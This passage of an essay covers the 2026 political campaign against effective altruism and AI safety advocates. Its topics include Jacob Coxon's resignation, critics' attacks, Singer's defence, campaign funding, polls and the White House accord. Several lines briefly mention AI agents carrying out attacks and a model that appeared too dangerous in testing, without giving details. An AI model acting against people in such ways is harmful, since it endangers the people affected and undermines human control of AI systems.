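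The newspaper also links the letter to two bills introduced on 23 July, within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the attack as his reason. Jay Obernolte introduced an amended FRONTIER Act the same day. The Stanford Review points out that Anthropic ranks second among contributors to Lieu's campaign and first among contributors to Obernolte's. Companies cannot legally give to federal candidates, so such rankings normally count donations from employees and company political committees. Obernolte had published a draft of his bill on 4 June, before the attack, and AI safety groups had opposed it, which a disciplined network planning to use the bill would be unlikely to do.

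OpenAI disclosed the attack and called in Redwood to analyse it, while its president was the largest known donor to the super PAC fighting stricter AI rules. Altman endorsed Amodei's essay, and so did Musk, who had taken OpenAI to court. It seems more likely that the attack worried people with very different interests than that effective altruists managed all of them.

There is much better evidence that the publicity around Coxon was planned. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread, so he must have spoken to the paper beforehand. His account had almost no history, yet Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project all reposted him within 15 minutes. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) adds that the fourteenth person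 to repost him worked on AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, and that Good Ventures had given Coxon a $20,000 scholarship in 2022.

Coxon's answers are not entirely consistent. When Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, he replied, "Not at all." But he told the profile's reporters that he had decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community. Both answers could be true if he meant to tell Baier that nobody else had organised his announcement. The second answer is fuller, and it makes the fast reposts unsurprising, because people who had advised him may well have known when to expect the announcement.

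The AI researcher Ben Goertzel goes further in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He portrays Coxon as a long-time "doomer" who entered the big AI companies and chose his moment to speak, though he accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. Coxon's history only partly fits this picture of an infiltrator. He read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and spent time among London's rationalists. But his colleagues at OpenAI did not know him as especially vocal about safety, and he stayed in pretraining even when a friend tried to persuade him to leave because the work was dangerous.

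Coxon said that he left Anthropic before his shares vested and would not profit if his warning raised the company's value, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. Tallinn, by contrast, has a conflict of interest worth disclosing, whether or not he had anything to do with Coxon. He led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and the fund he finances supports groups that want to regulate the company and its rivals.

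The record suggests that advocates who had wanted a slowdown for years saw an alarming event, organised a letter, advised a man who was about to resign and spread his message quickly. This is fairly ordinary, and business groups do much the same when an event helps their cause. The Stanford Review admits that the recommendations "could very well serve to mitigate existential risk", so even it does not treat the network as proof that the warnings are false.

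### Shrimp, foreign aid and AI rules

In 2024 opponents of SB 1047 used the EA label to link a bill on audits and safety plans to fears of an AI apocalypse. In 2026 critics also used the movement's other causes to discredit its views on AI. This could appeal to readers who had never thought about AI policy but already had strong opinions about foreign aid or insects.

Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism*, for example, calls the movement a "secular cult". It cites Singer's views on infanticide, a 2015 article in which MacAskill and Amanda Askell discussed killing predators such as lions to reduce animal suffering, and a professor's defence of shrimp welfare. It then portrays effective altruists in AI as people who make apocalyptic prophecies and claim moral superiority. The 2015 article is presumably included because Askell now works at Anthropic, but her arguments about predators don't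 help decide whether an AI company should have to report a serious accident.

The memo's slogans contain some truth but distort the reasoning. Effective altruists mostly count foreigners and citizens equally, as Singer did in 1972. They send money abroad because it saves far more lives there. Animals of every kind received less than a tenth of the movement's money in 2025. The slogan "Future hypothetical people over the living" is more accurate, because Bostrom and the strong longtermists reach that conclusion when the number of future people is large enough.

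Other critics blamed effective altruists for things they had not done. Hot Air's *Do Altruists Make the World a Better Place?* (2026) presents the movement as the latest in a long history of failed philanthropy, including forced sterilisation and the banning of the pesticide DDT, and blames the DDT ban for many malaria deaths. Those campaigns began decades before the term "effective altruism" was in use, and the movement's best-known programme protects people from malaria with insecticide-treated nets. The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard* says that effective altruists usually donate to prevent unlikely world-ending events, but in 2025 global health received more than all catastrophic risks combined.

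People on the left attacked the movement at the same time for nearly the opposite reason. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in The New Republic, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth and building an oligarchy. The administration feared that effective altruists would stifle the AI industry, while Gyauch-Lewis thought they served the industry's owners. Each side can cite Moskovitz as evidence, since he has invested in Anthropic and given grants to its critics.

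The reprinted Economist editorial is more useful than either attack because it separates the movement's strange ideas from its power. It calls the administration's insults "too crude" and credits effective altruists with predicting AI's rapid progress. Its worry is that some of them think only they can be trusted with the technology. Effective altruists fear an AI that pursues a single wrong goal, but a small group of people can make the same mistake. The editorial also notes that they helped to start several competing AI companies, which probably sped up the race they wanted to control. This criticism is relevant to regulation because it supports more outside oversight of Anthropic, including by people with no tie to the movement.

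### The defence

Peter Singer answered in a newspaper column and a newsletter. In the column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he says he first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. He complains that the memo's writer collected his most controversial opinions on unrelated subjects without showing that they had influenced the movement. He cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with effective altruism, in which 61% would have put the movement's resources into the present suffering of people and animals, while 35% preferred long-term causes, which then included AI safety.

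Singer admits that opinion inside and outside the movement has since shifted towards AI, so the survey describes the movement before the events that led to the attacks. He has often criticised what he sees as excessive attention to extinction, but he no longer regards dangerous AI as a problem for the distant future. He fears that Trump will make AI safety a partisan issue, as Trump did with climate change, and so prevent international cooperation.

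Singer returned to the subject on 20 October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, which Jamil (2026) posted on his newsletter. Singer contrasts the administration's cuts to foreign aid, which he says have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, with the more than 340,000 lives that GiveWell expects its donors' gifts to save. He puts those gifts at $1.4 billion in the newsletter and $2.6 billion in the column. These totals work out at about $4,100 and $7,600 per life, both within the range that GiveWell reports for nets.

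The comparison answers the charge that the movement does not care about living people, but it does not show that slowing AI is wise. Singer bases that case on the recent attacks by AI agents, which he takes as evidence that the movement was right to warn that AI might not do what people want. He also concedes part of the administration's story when he writes that effective altruists "inspired leaders at AI labs" to call for pacing.

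Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism was more conciliatory. He told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that it could explain them better. He saw the attention as an opportunity because people were now curious, and said the movement was recovering after several hard years. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement has no leader, even though "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

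Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who has worked on AI policy, was less comfortable with that silence. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026), she writes that much of the movement "isn’t speaking up in this moment". She lists work that hardly featured in the attacks, such as early funding for campaigns to build more housing, the final trial of a cheap malaria vaccine, and efforts to ban the pesticides that people in poor farming countries often use to kill themselves. She notes that such bans cut suicides in Sri Lanka by about 70%.

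The welfare charities had an obvious reason to stay silent. A malaria charity gains little by joining a fight with the president about AI, and it might lose donors who disagree with AI safety groups. But if only the people who work on AI defend the movement, the public will keep hearing mainly about AI. The welfare charities also had better evidence than anyone else against the claim that effective altruists neglect people alive today.

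### Extinction and narrower dangers

Olvera also defends AI safety by separating it from its most pessimistic members. Most people she knows in the field work on concrete problems such as computer chips, cybersecurity, export controls and the ways models fail. Many joined because they care about AI. They have little interest in effective altruism, and some would rather not use the name "AI safety". She thinks the field is becoming a separate movement.

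The pessimists' best-known statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so governments must stop anyone from building it. Someone who believes this will see little value in a law like SB 53, because a company could publish its safety framework, follow it and still build a superintelligence that kills everyone. But someone who mainly fears a cyberattack or an engineered disease may think that tests, security rules and incident reports would remove much of the danger.

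Olvera describes the people who put the chance of extinction above 50% as a loud minority. She cites William MacAskill, a founder of the movement who did more than almost anyone to popularise longtermism. He reviewed the book and found both it and its arguments disappointing. Such a basic disagreement contradicts the administration's picture of one ideology that produces one demand. Olvera also suspects that some pessimists privately think extinction is less likely than they say, but "convey certainty to spur action". She bases this on conversations, so outsiders can't check it, but if it is true, people will trust the field less when they find out.

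The line between the two camps is less clear than she suggests. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% over a decade may be well below 50%, but it is at least a hundred times the cautious 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill assumed over a century. Hubinger still works at Anthropic. Coxon said he is definitely a doomer if that means someone who thinks "we're going to die if we don't change what we're doing". Yet he welcomed agreements between American companies to pace their work, which fall far short of a worldwide ban. People's demands depend on what they think governments will accept as well as on how frightened they are.

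More limited demands have usually attracted wider alliances. By April 2026 labour unions and a conservative think tank had signed a Future of Life Institute declaration that called for keeping people in charge of AI and making AI companies accountable. The declaration did not require signatories to share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that these new allies don't necessarily share them.

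### Irreplaceable and the paid organisers

Irreplaceable, a student campaign that began on 28 August, took the more radical side. It wants governments to pause AI and put it under public control. It planned walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October and recruited veterans of the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that Irreplaceable offered organisers $2,000 a week to coordinate about a dozen campuses each, build political partnerships and work with online creators. Over a year that would be $104,000, almost exactly what Horizon paid most of its fellows in Congress in 2023.

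Protos calls the campaign "ostensibly grassroots" and quotes a sceptic who accused it of astroturfing, or paying for a movement made to look spontaneous. It cites The Atlantic, which had identified Jeremy Ornstein as a strategist for Irreplaceable who also works at the Center for AI Safety. The founder of an AI safety fellowship had also told the EA community that the campaign originated at the centre. Open Philanthropy has given the centre millions of dollars, so an indirect tie to EA money is plausible.

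A direct link is unproven. Irreplaceable's website names an Education Fund and an Action Fund but no donors, and Protos published no reply from the group. Paying organisers is also normal for political campaigns and doesn't mean that the students who join are insincere. The better complaint is about secrecy, because a campaign that demands public control of AI can hardly object when the public asks who pays for it. Publishing a list of donors would settle the question.

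Paid communication was already common in the field. The Future of Life Institute started a programme in 2025 to fund online content about AI safety and had supported 30 projects by April 2026. Some of the videos avoid the darkest forecasts and cover how fast AI is improving or how existing systems misbehave. Critics who believe Sacks's theory will see this as propaganda, although AI companies and their investors also pay to influence opinion on a larger scale.

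### Polls, bills and an accord

If the attacks were meant to make people less afraid of AI, there is little sign that they worked. The available polls asked different questions:

| Poll | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | Published March 2026 | 66% of American adults agreed that AI development should slow down |
| Politico | Reported 23 September 2026 | 63% of Americans believed AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity |
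| Quinnipiac | Cited 20 October 2026 | More than two-thirds of Americans were concerned about the rate of AI development |
| NBC exit poll | 3 November 2026 | Two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good |

Forlini thinks that fear of AI seems to have grown since the attacks began. The polls can't confirm this because their questions differed, but they show that most people were already worried in March, before the letter, the resignation or the slogan. New incidents also make it hard to isolate the campaign's effect. In late September, OpenAI dropped plans to release its latest model after the model appeared too dangerous in testing. That news probably alarmed people more than the Pentagon's posts reassured them.

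Effective altruism itself may not have suffered much either. Singer cites a poll in The Economist in which most people familiar with the movement's principles supported it. Those people were probably more sympathetic to begin with, and most of the slogan's audience had never heard of the movement.

Congress continued to work on AI across party lines despite the attacks. According to The Stanford Review, 27 members of Congress reposted Coxon's thread. Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, kept their FRONTIER Act alive through the autumn, though it had not passed by late November.

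The administration also acted, though it did not move towards binding rules. On 29 September, less than a week after the memo became public, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Outside audits were among the measures that safety groups had failed to get from California in 2024 and 2025.

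The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that breaks it risks embarrassment, while one that broke SB 1047 could have faced a fine of 10% of its training costs. Even so, on 29 September, fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed an agreement on outside auditors with the company his allies were attacking.
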